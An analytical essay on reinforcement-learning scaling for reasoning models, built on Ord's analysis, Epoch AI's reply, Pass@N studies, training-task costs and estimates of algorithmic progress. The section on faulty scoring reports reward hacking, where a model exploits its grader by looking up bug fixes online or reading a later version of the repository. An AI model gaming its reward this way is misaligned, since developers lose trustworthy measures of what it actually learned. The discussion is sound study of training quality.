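Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's charts to try to measure how much each increase in RL compute improves a model. It concludes that increasing RL compute improves the model much less than increasing inference compute does.

OpenAI published a chart with o1 in September 2024 whose two panels plot AIME scores against compute on a logarithmic scale. Each panel covers a hundredfold increase in compute. The score rises from about 20% to about 80% as the model gets more inference compute to answer each question, and from about 33% to about 66% as RL compute increases.

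Ord describes the slope of the RL line as almost exactly half that of the inference line. If it is exactly half, RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% takes two tenfold increases in inference compute, so it would take four in RL compute, or a factor of 10,000.

The endpoints he gives imply a factor smaller than 10,000. A rise from 33% to 66% over two tenfold increases in compute is 16.5 points for each, so a gain of 60 points takes 60 / 16.5 = 3.64 tenfold increases, or about 4,300 times as much compute. The two estimates differ this much because of a difference of only 1.5 points in the slope. Since the slope is in the exponent, small errors in reading the chart have large effects. If the true endpoints were 31% and 68%, the factor would be about 1,750.

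His second source is a chart from the launch of o3, which covers four tenfold increases, three from o1's training and one from o3's. On a different version of the AIME, the score rises from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points for each tenfold increase. This implies a factor of about 7,400. The chart covers a much wider range than the first one, so it is better evidence that the returns are this low. But o1 and o3 may also have differed in their training problems or methods, in which case some of the rise did not come from compute.

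Ord then compares finished models and finds that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much RL compute, so this fits the charts, since three is about the square root of ten. He finds the same threefold difference between o3 and GPT-5 on programming and science tests, and notes that it would fit if GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in RL compute. OpenAI hasn't said whether it did, so this comparison can't confirm the rule.

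The last step, which compares RL with pre-training, is the least certain. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, estimated that a hundredfold increase in training compute improves performance about as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, matching one GPT-sized step with RL alone would take 1,000,000 times more RL compute. Using the slopes from the chart's endpoints, the factor would be about 285,000. Neither increase is feasible from RL's current scale. Grok 4 trained on 200,000 GPUs, and Ord calculates that a millionfold increase would require replacing each of those GPUs with five data centres of 200,000 GPUs each.

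He estimated that RL compute had grown about a millionfold by November 2025 while at most doubling the total compute for training. He expected 10 or 100 times more RL to bring perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability, after which scaling would no longer be cheap.

Unless a better method also changes the slope, it raises scores only as much as the equivalent increase in compute would. On the o1 line, multiplying compute by 3 adds about 8 points on the AIME, so replacing DAPO's loss with CISPO, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 1.2, would add little more than 1 point.

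The small amount of information in each rollout can't fully explain the low slope. If RL needed 10,000 times more compute than pre-training at every stage, its line would move to the right but keep its slope. For the slope to be lower, returns have to get worse as training continues, and longer rollouts could cause that. In R1-Zero's training, for example, responses grew steadily longer. If rollout length grows in proportion to the number of rollouts so far, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times more compute produces only 10 times more rollouts. A score that rose linearly with the log of the number of rollouts would then have half the slope when plotted against the log of compute.

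### How much of the gain comes from longer reasoning?

Ord also argues that RL helps mainly by teaching a model to make good use of longer reasoning. His example is Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, which the company probably derived from Sonnet 3.6. He uses Epoch AI data to compare the two models' AIME scores at different token counts. With answers as long as 3.6's, the newer model would have scored only slightly higher. But it could also reason for about 30 times longer, and its score rose by about 30 points for each tenfold increase in length, so the extra length added roughly 44 points.

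A developer pays for training once but for inference every time someone uses the model. According to Ord, the first reasoning models cost about 1% more to train than their base models but about 30 times more to run when achieving their best scores. Companies were already spending more on running models than on training them.

However, dividing the gain between RL and length is somewhat arbitrary. The older model couldn't have gained 44 points just by writing 30 times more, because RL taught the newer model to use the extra length. The effects of RL and length depend on each other, much like those of the overlapping fixes in ScaleRL. He is still right that a user who wants most of the improvement has to pay for most of the tokens.

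RL can also save tokens, as the comparison of o1 with o3 suggests. Suppose ten times more RL improves performance as much as three times more tokens. A developer that spends R on RL and D on running the model over its lifetime can then spend either another 9R on training or another 2D on tokens. RL costs less if R is below about 22% of D. This condition was easy to meet when RL cost 1% of pre-training. If RL costs as much as pre-training, the next tenfold increase pays for itself only if the developer spends at least 4.5 times that amount on running the model. A company with many users may therefore still have reason to increase RL even when returns are low.

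### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) agrees with much of this, including that harder tasks often require more steps, but disputes two of Ord's conclusions.

Its first objection is that longer reasoning won't stay expensive, because the price of any fixed level of ability falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell by only about a factor of three. That is a rate of about fivefold per year, at the low end of Epoch AI's very rough estimate of 5 to 10. At tenfold per year, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

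Epoch AI cautions that the measured fall in cost may be too large, because small models trained to copy larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and can be brittle elsewhere. It adds that there is probably a size below which a model can't have strong general abilities. Even a very fast fall wouldn't fully answer Ord, whose main concern is the newest abilities. If each year's best model needs ten times more tokens and the cost per unit of ability falls tenfold, the best model costs as much to run as the year before. Users get a better model for the same money, but companies can't increase inference more than tenfold a year without charging more.

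The second objection is that Ord's estimate of the returns to RL comes from very little data. He reads slopes from a few points on charts whose compute axes had no numbers, so 10,000 is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. The missing numbers are less of a problem than they seem, because OpenAI later released a version of the o1 chart that shows relative compute, and Ord uses it to confirm that both panels cover a factor of 100. The absolute amount of compute and how OpenAI trained the models remain unknown.

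Epoch AI also argues that better methods have probably made the slope steeper since o3, because OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small share of the total. As evidence that the method matters, Epoch AI cites Khatri and colleagues' comparison of recipes, in which the slope with ScaleRL was more than twice that with GRPO.

### Could a better recipe double the slope?

Doubling the slope would substantially change Ord's conclusion. Going from 20% to 80% would take two tenfold increases in compute instead of four, so the total increase would be a factor of 100 rather than 10,000. A compute multiplier of 100 that left the slope unchanged would reduce the compute needed by the same factor once, but not again for the next 60 points.

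The ScaleRL comparison is weak evidence that this has happened. As Epoch AI acknowledges, Khatri and colleagues used much less compute than OpenAI. By the first section's arithmetic, even their longest run took only around 10²² FLOP, and the recipe comparison used shorter runs. The largest pre-training runs were already above 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025.

The range of compute is an even bigger problem than the amount. GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, and the curve fits normally leave out the first 1,500. The GRPO slope therefore covers roughly a fourfold increase in compute, whereas OpenAI's charts cover a hundredfold and a ten-thousandfold increase. A slope measured over such a short range also depends on where on the curve it is measured, because ScaleRL's curves level off. With the fitted steepness of about 2, a run goes from 20% to 80% of its total gain when compute quadruples,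 and then gains little more. This does not mean that OpenAI could get from 20% to 80% on the AIME by quadrupling its RL compute.

GRPO is also a weak baseline. In a stable recipe, going back to DAPO's loss lowered the steepness by only about 12%. Much of the difference between ScaleRL and GRPO probably comes from fixing faults in GRPO that OpenAI may never have had. In Ord's o3 chart, o3's gains roughly continue o1's line, with no sign of an improving slope.

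Epoch AI may still be right that slopes have improved since then. It expects much of the improvement to have come from better and more varied training tasks, which the ScaleRL comparison didn't test because every recipe trained on the same mathematics problems. To settle this, someone would need to publish scores for an old and a new recipe over at least a hundredfold range of compute, preferably starting from the same large base model.

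### Meta's curve for Muse Spark

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) reports the most relevant newer result from a large company. As RL continued, the model's success rate on its training problems rose roughly linearly with the log of the number of training steps. So did its pass@16, the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts. If the model were only becoming more consistent on problems it could already solve, its success rate would have improved much more than its pass@16. Meta also reports smooth improvement on tasks outside the training data, which is better evidence of a real gain in ability.

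The result suggests that a large, stable run can keep improving without an obvious plateau, but it doesn't provide a slope to compare with Ord's. Meta measured RL compute in steps, and a step takes more compute when the model writes longer answers. Scores that follow a straight line when plotted against steps could therefore follow a flatter one against FLOP. Meta estimated that its pre-training needed less than a tenth of the compute of its earlier Llama 4 Maverick to reach the same ability, but it gave no such estimate for RL.

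Muse Spark also shows that more RL does not always lengthen a model's reasoning. Meta rewarded correct answers but penalized thinking time. On some tests, including the AIME, the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further by lengthening its answers again. Such a penalty might also keep training steps from using more and more compute, which is one possible cause of RL's low slope.

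### Larger models, more compute and repeated problems

Controlled experiments can measure RL's returns more precisely than company charts, though with much smaller runs. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, and repeated each setup three times. They used GRPO with the same settings throughout. Their measure is the failure rate L, the share of 500 held-out problems that the model gets wrong. It followed

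log L = −k(N) · log C + E(N)

where C is compute, N is the number of parameters, and E(N) sets the starting level for each size. The slope k(N) grows with the size of the model but approaches a limit:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀ / N)

For the base models, they fitted K_max = 0.135 and N₀ = 13.1 billion parameters, the size at which the slope is half its limit. These values give the following returns:

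| Model size | Slope k | Fall in failure rate with ten times more compute | Compute needed to halve the failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion | 0.047 | 10% | 2.5 million times |
| 14 billion | 0.070 | 15% | 21,000 times |
| 32 billion | 0.096 | 20% | 1,400 times |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 23% | 430 times |
| No limit on size | 0.135 | 27% | 170 times |

The last column extends the fitted lines far beyond the data, since each run covered only about a hundredfold range of compute. It still shows that the returns to RL depend strongly on the base model, with the 72-billion-parameter model gaining more than twice as much from a tenfold increase in compute as the 7-billion-parameter model. At small compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the largest one because each update takes less compute, which allows more updates within the same budget.

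By this formula, the 72-billion-parameter model would need about 190,000 times more compute to go from 20% to 80%. That is even higher than Ord's factor of 10,000, but there are good reasons not to treat it as confirmation. Tan and colleagues used plain GRPO and limited answers to 4,096 tokens, so the models had little room to learn longer reasoning. Each run had only about 100 updates, roughly one pass through the problems, and Khatri and colleagues leave this early period out of their fits. The problems also became harder during each run, which mixes the effects of more compute and harder training data.

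Bigger models may not raise the slope much further. According to the fits, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen models had reached 72% to 85% of the slope's limit, depending on the model version and the fitting method. These estimates are tentative because they depend heavily on a single model size at the end of the range, and Tan and colleagues couldn't test a larger Qwen2.5 model.

They repeated the experiment on Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The same formula fitted well, which they take as a sign that RL determines how scores scale, whatever the model family. But for instruction-tuned models, the limit on the slope was 0.128 for Qwen and 0.089 for Llama, so a very large Llama model would gain less from each tenfold increase in compute than a very large Qwen model.

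Tan and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on smaller and smaller sets of problems, repeating each problem more often to keep the total amount of training the same. Up to 25 repetitions made no significant difference to the final score, but at 100 the models began to overfit. A developer with a limited supply of good problems can therefore use considerably more compute on them before needing new ones, at least in runs of this length.

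With more RL compute on mathematics, the models improved on mathematics tests from outside the training set but barely improved at programming and science, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. A developer that wants better results in those other subjects would probably have to run RL on tasks from each of them.

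## What the base model and the training tasks contribute

The base model and the training tasks both affect how much a model gains from a given amount of RL compute. Developers usually improve both at the same time as their RL methods, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

### Why a better base model can look like a better method

In the ScaleRL experiments by Khatri and colleagues, Llama 4 Scout beat the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute and had a much higher performance ceiling. Scout did this even though it uses about 17 billion parameters per token, and so needs roughly twice as much arithmetic for each one.

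A change of base model can distort a compute multiplier even when the RL method stays the same. Suppose RL adds 5 points to an old model's score with each tenfold increase in compute, and a new base model scores 5 points higher at the same RL compute. The old model would need ten times the RL compute to catch up, so a researcher who overlooked the change of base model would calculate a multiplier of 10. If the new model also gains 6 points per tenfold increase, the apparent multiplier grows to about 16 after one such increase and 25 after two.

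*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* measured both effects in small models that play chess, where varying the pre-training takes little compute and every move can be checked. The researchers pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on sample lines of play, and then ran GRPO on chess puzzles, giving a reward only if every move was right.

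Models that predicted human moves better after pre-training also scored higher after RL. The rank correlation between pre-training prediction error and the score after RL had a magnitude of 0.93 at the smallest RL compute and 0.99 at the largest. Scores also rose faster with RL compute in models that had seen more pre-training data, and the amount of data affected this slope more than model size did. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text, across 14 checkpoints taken between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pre-training.

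Epoch AI suspects that RL curves have become steeper since o3. If so, more pre-training could be part of the reason. The chess results were less regular on easy puzzles, where the stronger models already had near-perfect scores.

The chess experiments also suggest that RL is a poor use of compute until the base model is reasonably good. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5% on small budgets to 32% on large ones. A formula fitted to all the runs gives a best share of about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million. Both are well below the roughly equal split in xAI's chart for Grok 4. But the chess runs used at most about 10²⁰ FLOP for RL, so they are weak evidence about the best split for a frontier model.

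The base model also affects which abilities improve. Cheng and colleagues trained a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems they had used for Qwen. On a tool-use test, Qwen's score fell from 30.9% to 22.7%, while Gemma's rose from 43.3% to 52.6%. On a planning test, Qwen gained 12 points and Gemma lost 4. A researcher who tested only one model could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about how well the training transfers.

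### Does RL add abilities or make existing ones likelier?

If the base model matters this much, RL may only bring out abilities the model already gained in pre-training. Researchers usually test this with Pass@N, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in N attempts. Meta reported this measure for Muse Spark with N = 16. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its Pass@N is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

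Pass@N can fall while the ordinary score, Pass@1, rises. For example, a base model that solves one problem half the time and another 1% of the time has an average Pass@1 of 25.5% and an average Pass@256 of 96% across the two. If RL raises the first success rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0.01%, Pass@1 rises to 45% but Pass@256 falls to 51%, because the model now rarely solves the second problem even in 256 attempts.

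Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. RL-trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but their base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one of the team's own runs, the average success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while Pass@256 fell.

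"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the RL-trained model solved. It also gave a high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions, although the paper checks this on only two problems. By contrast, a Qwen model distilled from R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts.

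Lucky guesses complicate these comparisons. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Models don't guess at random, but a base model that writes more varied answers has more chances to get lucky. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems that each model had answered correctly. The base model had a valid solution to five of six problems, excluding one unclear case, and the RL-trained model had one for four of six.

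Those numbers are too small to settle much, but the programming results support the same conclusion, and a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. Grading the reasoning as well as the answer can still change the comparison between base and RL-trained models, as it did in work by Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) that Cheng and colleagues cite.

### Why coverage can rise as well as fall

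The best-known contrary result is from *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 updates and 16,000 GPU-hours. According to Khatri and colleagues, this longer training uncovered solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. *ProRL* also used resets, entropy controls and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, so training length may not be the only reason for its success.

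Cheng and colleagues found changes in both directions with the same trained model. They sampled 1,024 responses per problem from their 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after RL on mathematics:

| Benchmark | Pass@1 before and after RL | Pass@1024 before and after RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% |
| 2024 AIME | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| 2025 AIME | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
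| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% → 25.8% | 63.1% → 63.7% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |

The fall on the 2024 AIME and the rise on the 2025 exam are only two problems each. The BoxNet result is stronger evidence. The model trained only on mathematics, yet it solved 50% more BoxNet problems within 1,024 attempts. When the training data also included programming problems, Pass@1024 reached 67%. Gemma's Pass@1024 on BoxNet rose from 16% to 30% even though its Pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%.

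Cheng and colleagues attribute the changes in both directions to a shift in how often the model chooses each reasoning strategy. In their mathematical model, the policy first picks a strategy from a fixed library and then carries it out. RL makes the strategies that worked on the training problems more likely on similar problems. The policy then solves a new problem more often if it needs one of those strategies, and less often if it needs a different one.

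When N is large, Pass@N is most sensitive to small changes in how often the model uses rare strategies. If RL raises the success rate on a problem from 0.05% to 0.25%, the chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts rises from 40% to 92%. The opposite change lowers it from 92% to 40%. RL can therefore raise Pass@1024 considerably without teaching the model any new strategy.

This theory shows that reweighting existing strategies is enough to produce the results, but it can't rule out new strategies because it assumes a fixed library of strategies. The model's solutions give mixed evidence. Across 240 questions with 16 responses each, RL reduced the average number of different strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the RL-trained model's responses used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. For one programming question,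 all 16 of the base model's responses compared pairs directly, while 11 of the RL-trained model's responses used binary search.

A base model may already use a strategy that doesn't appear in a sample of 16 responses. If it uses the strategy 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that none of the 16 responses will include it.

Other studies follow individual problems during training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) examined RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), meaning RL with automatic checks. It found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during RL, but more problems stopped being solvable, so the total fell despite these gains. Some of the gains may be luck. A base model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail 256 times in a row in 60% of cases, and might well succeed in the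 next 256 attempts without any RL training.

Researchers also disagree about when coverage rises. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training narrows coverage and prolonged training can widen it. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports that coverage on the 2025 AIME and Minerva rose partway through training but ended below its initial level.

Chess gives a more direct view, because researchers can estimate the probability that a model will choose each legal move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, RL on easy puzzles mostly raised the probability of correct moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. It also reinforced wrong moves the model already favoured, which helps explain why Pass@16 barely changed for the larger models even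 as Pass@1 improved.

### What the dispute means for better algorithms

If RL can only make a base model's existing solutions more likely, the best possible algorithm would let the trained model solve on its first attempt every problem the base model can solve in many attempts. Yue and colleagues measured how far six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, were from this limit by subtracting each trained model's Pass@1 from the base model's Pass@256. The gaps were similar, ranging from 42.6 to 43.9 percentage points.

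The size of the gap suggests that a much better algorithm could exist, and the six algorithms' similar results suggest that they have made little progress toward it. But the gap probably overstates the room for improvement, because some of the base model's 256 attempts succeed by luck. On this view, a new algorithm could have a large compute multiplier and still be limited by pre-training. Raising that limit would take a better base model or a stronger model to copy.

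*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that ordinary RL can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model contains. It suggests treating easy and hard problems differently, because concentrating on one solution helps on easy problems but can eliminate rare correct solutions on hard ones.

If RL can add abilities, the base model doesn't set a fixed ceiling on performance, and the main obstacle is finding the first success. For a problem that the model solves once in a million attempts, GRPO with groups of 16 would need about 62,500 groups to find one success. An algorithm that learns from failed attempts, as SDPO does, might need only a tiny fraction of that. Its compute multiplier could be very large on such problems, and it could also raise the ceiling.

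In the reweighting explanation, which falls between these two views, pre-training supplies the strategies, but the algorithm and the choice of problems determine whether RL strengthens the rare ones or loses them. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that RL tends to favour problems the base model already solves easily, and that concentrating on problems with a low chance of success improved coverage. This could raise the performance ceiling of a long run by keeping rare solutions available to learn from, even if Pass@1 rises more slowly at first.

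For most uses, it hardly matters whether a solution was absent or appeared once in 10,000 attempts. Nobody can rely on an ability that rare unless a checker can pick out the one success, and 10,000 attempts take far more compute than one. The distinction matters more for forecasting how far RL can go from a given base model. The best measurements of coverage mostly come from short runs on small models, and Meta's report that Muse Spark's Pass@16 kept rising doesn't settle the question for large ones. Yue and colleagues saw base models overtake RL-trained models only at tens or hundreds of attempts, so 16 may be too few to reveal a loss of coverage.

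### How developers build training tasks

For a January 2026 article in Epoch AI's newsletter, Chris Barber and JS Denain asked 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build environments about the supply of training tasks. In their terms, the environment determines which actions the model can take and what happens when it takes them. A task adds an instruction and a grader that scores the result.

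For a programming task, a developer might take a version of a software repository that fails some tests, ask the model to fix the bug, and rerun the tests. Such an environment often serves only one task, because setting up another repository costs little. For office work, a company might build a copy of a spreadsheet program and use it for hundreds of tasks, such as making a table of revenue by region. The grader compares the model's table with a reference solution.

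Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to several people Barber and Denain interviewed. Complex programming tasks occasionally cost $20,000. A buyer who wants exclusive rights pays four to five times as much as one who shares the tasks with other developers.

The environment can be a large extra expense. Kourabi and Patel say a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack. If that copy supports 300 tasks, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each.

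In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt calculates how many environments a large developer could afford. He guesses that OpenAI would spend around $30 billion in 2025 and Anthropic around $6 billion. A company with a budget in the tens of billions could spend a twentieth of it, or about $1 billion, on environments. That would buy 10 million environments at $100 each, 1 million at $1,000 or 100,000 at $10,000. The $1 billion figure is plausible, since The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than that on environments over the following year.

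A developer also has to pay for the compute to train on each task. Greenblatt estimates this at $10 to $1,000 for a hard programming task, based on 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each. A commenter on the Redwood Research post argued that this was 10 or 100 times too low. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 from Mechanize, which sells environments and so benefits if buyers think cheap tasks cost more in the end.

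At Mechanize's figure, training on 10 million environments with one task each would cost $24 billion in compute, more than the roughly $19 billion that Barber and Denain give as OpenAI's projected research and development compute for 2026. Training on 100,000 would cost only $240 million. A developer with $1 billion for environments could therefore buy far more very cheap tasks than it had the compute to train on, which is a good reason to buy fewer and better ones.

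### How faulty scoring wastes compute

A cheap task can be a bad bargain if its grader makes mistakes. Suppose a grader rejects a share g of correct rollouts and accepts a share f of wrong ones. If the model's true success rate is p, its average reward is

p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f = f + (1 − f − g) · p

If rewards are assigned with error rates f and g, an improvement in the success rate p raises the average reward by only 1 − f − g times as much as it would without errors. When both error rates are 10%, the learning signal shrinks to 80% of its error-free size. At a success rate of one half, the random noise stays the same, so training needs 1 / 0.8² ≈ 1.56 times as many rollouts to get an equally clear signal.

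Wrongly accepted answers do more damage on hard problems. If the model succeeds 1% of the time and the grader accepts 1% of wrong answers, about half of the rewarded rollouts are wrong.

This arithmetic assumes that the grader's mistakes are random, but a model can learn to cause them. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named this problem, called reward hacking, as their main concern about quality. A model asked to fix a bug might look up the solution online, or read a later version of the repository that already contains the fix. The update rule reinforces the cheat as it would a real solution, so more RL compute makes the model better at cheating.

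Reward hacking can also distort a comparison between algorithms. The faster algorithm may find a flaw in the grader sooner, so its training reward rises earlier. A compute multiplier calculated from that reward would overstate the algorithm's efficiency gain. Testing with a separate, more rigorous grader would reveal the error.

Other tasks waste compute because they are impossible. A missing file or a badly written test can make every rollout fail, so the model learns nothing from the task under GRPO. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested including some tasks that the model can't solve yet, because they may become useful later in training. A developer can check that such a task is possible by asking another person to solve it without seeing the answer.

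If a fifth of a developer's tasks are faulty and training on each task takes $2,400 of compute, the developer wastes an average of $480 per task, more than the cheapest tasks cost. Paying up to $480 more for each task would therefore save money if it removed all the faults, even without counting any harm the faulty tasks do to the model.

Spending more on training tasks doesn't guarantee their quality. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work, including whether they had just asked a language model to do it. One researcher also complained that many builders use AI to quickly produce buggy copies of websites that are useless for training.

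### What counts as a better method

Better tasks raise the score from a given amount of RL compute, so they increase the measured compute multiplier just as a better loss function does. Whether this counts as a gain in algorithmic efficiency depends on how the developer got the tasks and what it would have to pay to get the same benefit again.

A program that generates tasks counts as a method gain. Once someone has written it, the developer can produce thousands of related problems for almost nothing, and so could a rival with the same code. Greenblatt expects companies to make many environments in batches this way. The gain is limited to the kinds of tasks the program can produce.

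Purchased human labour is an input, like chips. Suppose a company spends $100 million on new tasks, which cuts the cost of the RL compute it needs from $200 million to $100 million. The compute multiplier is 2, but the company has saved no money on that run. To get another gain of the same kind, it would probably have to buy more labour. If better quality control let the same workers produce twice as many good tasks, the increase would be a method gain, because the company would get more from the same spending.

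Total compute should include what models use to write and check tasks. Suppose reaching some score takes 1,000 units of RL compute with the old tasks and 400 with the new ones, but a model used 300 units to write the new tasks. The multiplier is 1,000 / 700, or 1.4, instead of the 2.5 we would get by counting only RL compute. If the developer uses the new tasks in four similar runs, each run accounts for 75 units of the writing compute, and the multiplier rises to 2.1. A new procedure that lets the model write equally good tasks with 100 units instead of 300 would be a method gain.

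Greenblatt treats progress in making environments as a form of algorithmic progress that multiplies the effect of both the money spent on environments and the compute spent on training. He expects it to carry over less well than other algorithmic progress to models built several years later. This may be partly because tasks become too easy as models improve. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees would drop a task once the model solved it about 70% of the time. The developer then needs a harder task, but can keep using a better loss function for as long as it works.

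## Estimates of algorithmic progress, and what they miss about RL

Several researchers have compared large numbers of published models to estimate how much less compute it takes each year to train a model to a given level of ability. Their central estimates range from about a 3-fold to about a 60-fold reduction per year. These estimates mostly reflect pre-training, and none of them measures how fast RL methods are improving.

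### Two ways to estimate the rate

The simpler way is to pick a score and track the least training compute any model has used to reach it. If the first model to reach the score used 10²⁵ FLOP and one released a year later used 10²⁴, the compute required fell tenfold in a year. When more than two models have set such records, researchers plot their compute on a log scale against release date and fit a line.

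This method needs few assumptions, but each score usually has only a handful of record-setting models, and two released close together can imply an absurd rate of progress. Epoch AI's example is GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

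The other way is to fit a statistical model of compute, time and capability to all the data at once. A simple version is

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k measures how much compute helps and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with exp(Δb / k) times less compute. The estimate is only as good as the assumed formula, and a small error in k matters a lot because k is inside the exponent.

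### About three times a year in pre-training

The usual reference is *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, which measured how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older collection. They assumed in their statistical model that better methods increase the effective size of a model and its training data by a constant percentage each year.

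Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This is an efficiency gain of 2.8 times per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. Extrapolating that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000 times, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. They deliberately left out post-training, so their result is a historical baseline for pre-training alone.

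Even for pre-training, the estimated rate could be very inaccurate, because the model assumes that everyone has equally good methods at any given time. If the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, the fit attributes some of the gains from those methods to compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. If the companies with the best methods have less compute, it overestimates progress. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this bias, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the estimate.

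### The Rosetta Stone estimate

Predicting Wikipedia text is very different from solving mathematics problems, but most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two to show long trends. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It assumes that a score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Two models can therefore be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link their benchmarks.

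To estimate k in the formula above, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, since the different sizes within each generation had the same training recipe. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The formula then gives exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6 times less compute each year.

Estimates from the three generations vary widely. Llama 2, with a k of 0.20, implies a rate of 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1, with a k of 0.12, implies 20 times a year. Statistical uncertainty within each generation widens the range to between 1 and 50, where 1 would mean no progress.

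### Sixteen to sixty times for catching up

The highest of the main estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher's post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Using models from 2023 to 2025, Scher tracked the least compute needed to reach a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The compute needed fell by a median of 16× a year. His average, weighted toward the score levels he trusted more, was 57×, which he rounds to 60×.

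The rates at individual score levels ranged from about 2× to about 30,000× a year. The largest rate is based on six models released within seven months. Leaving out that level would cut the weighted average from 57× to about 25×, so the median is the safer figure.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who also worked on the Rosetta Stone study, considers this spread a sign that the method is unreliable. He first suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. He withdrew that claim after Scher removed both models and got an average of 44 and the same median, 16. Shah also agreed that 3 times a year is too low for the quantity Scher was measuring.

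That quantity is catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed for an existing ability falls. Frontier progress is how much the best models would improve if their developers had better methods but no more compute. Catch-up progress is probably faster, because followers can distil an existing model and already know that its abilities are achievable. The Rosetta Stone study left out distilled models, which makes it more relevant to frontier progress.

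Anson Ho, who co-wrote both the 2024 study and the Rosetta Stone study, wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026 that his best guess for algorithmic progress was about 10 times a year, counting all training compute. He gave an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, and said his answer might change from day to day.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute per year | Range |
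| --- | --- | --- | --- |
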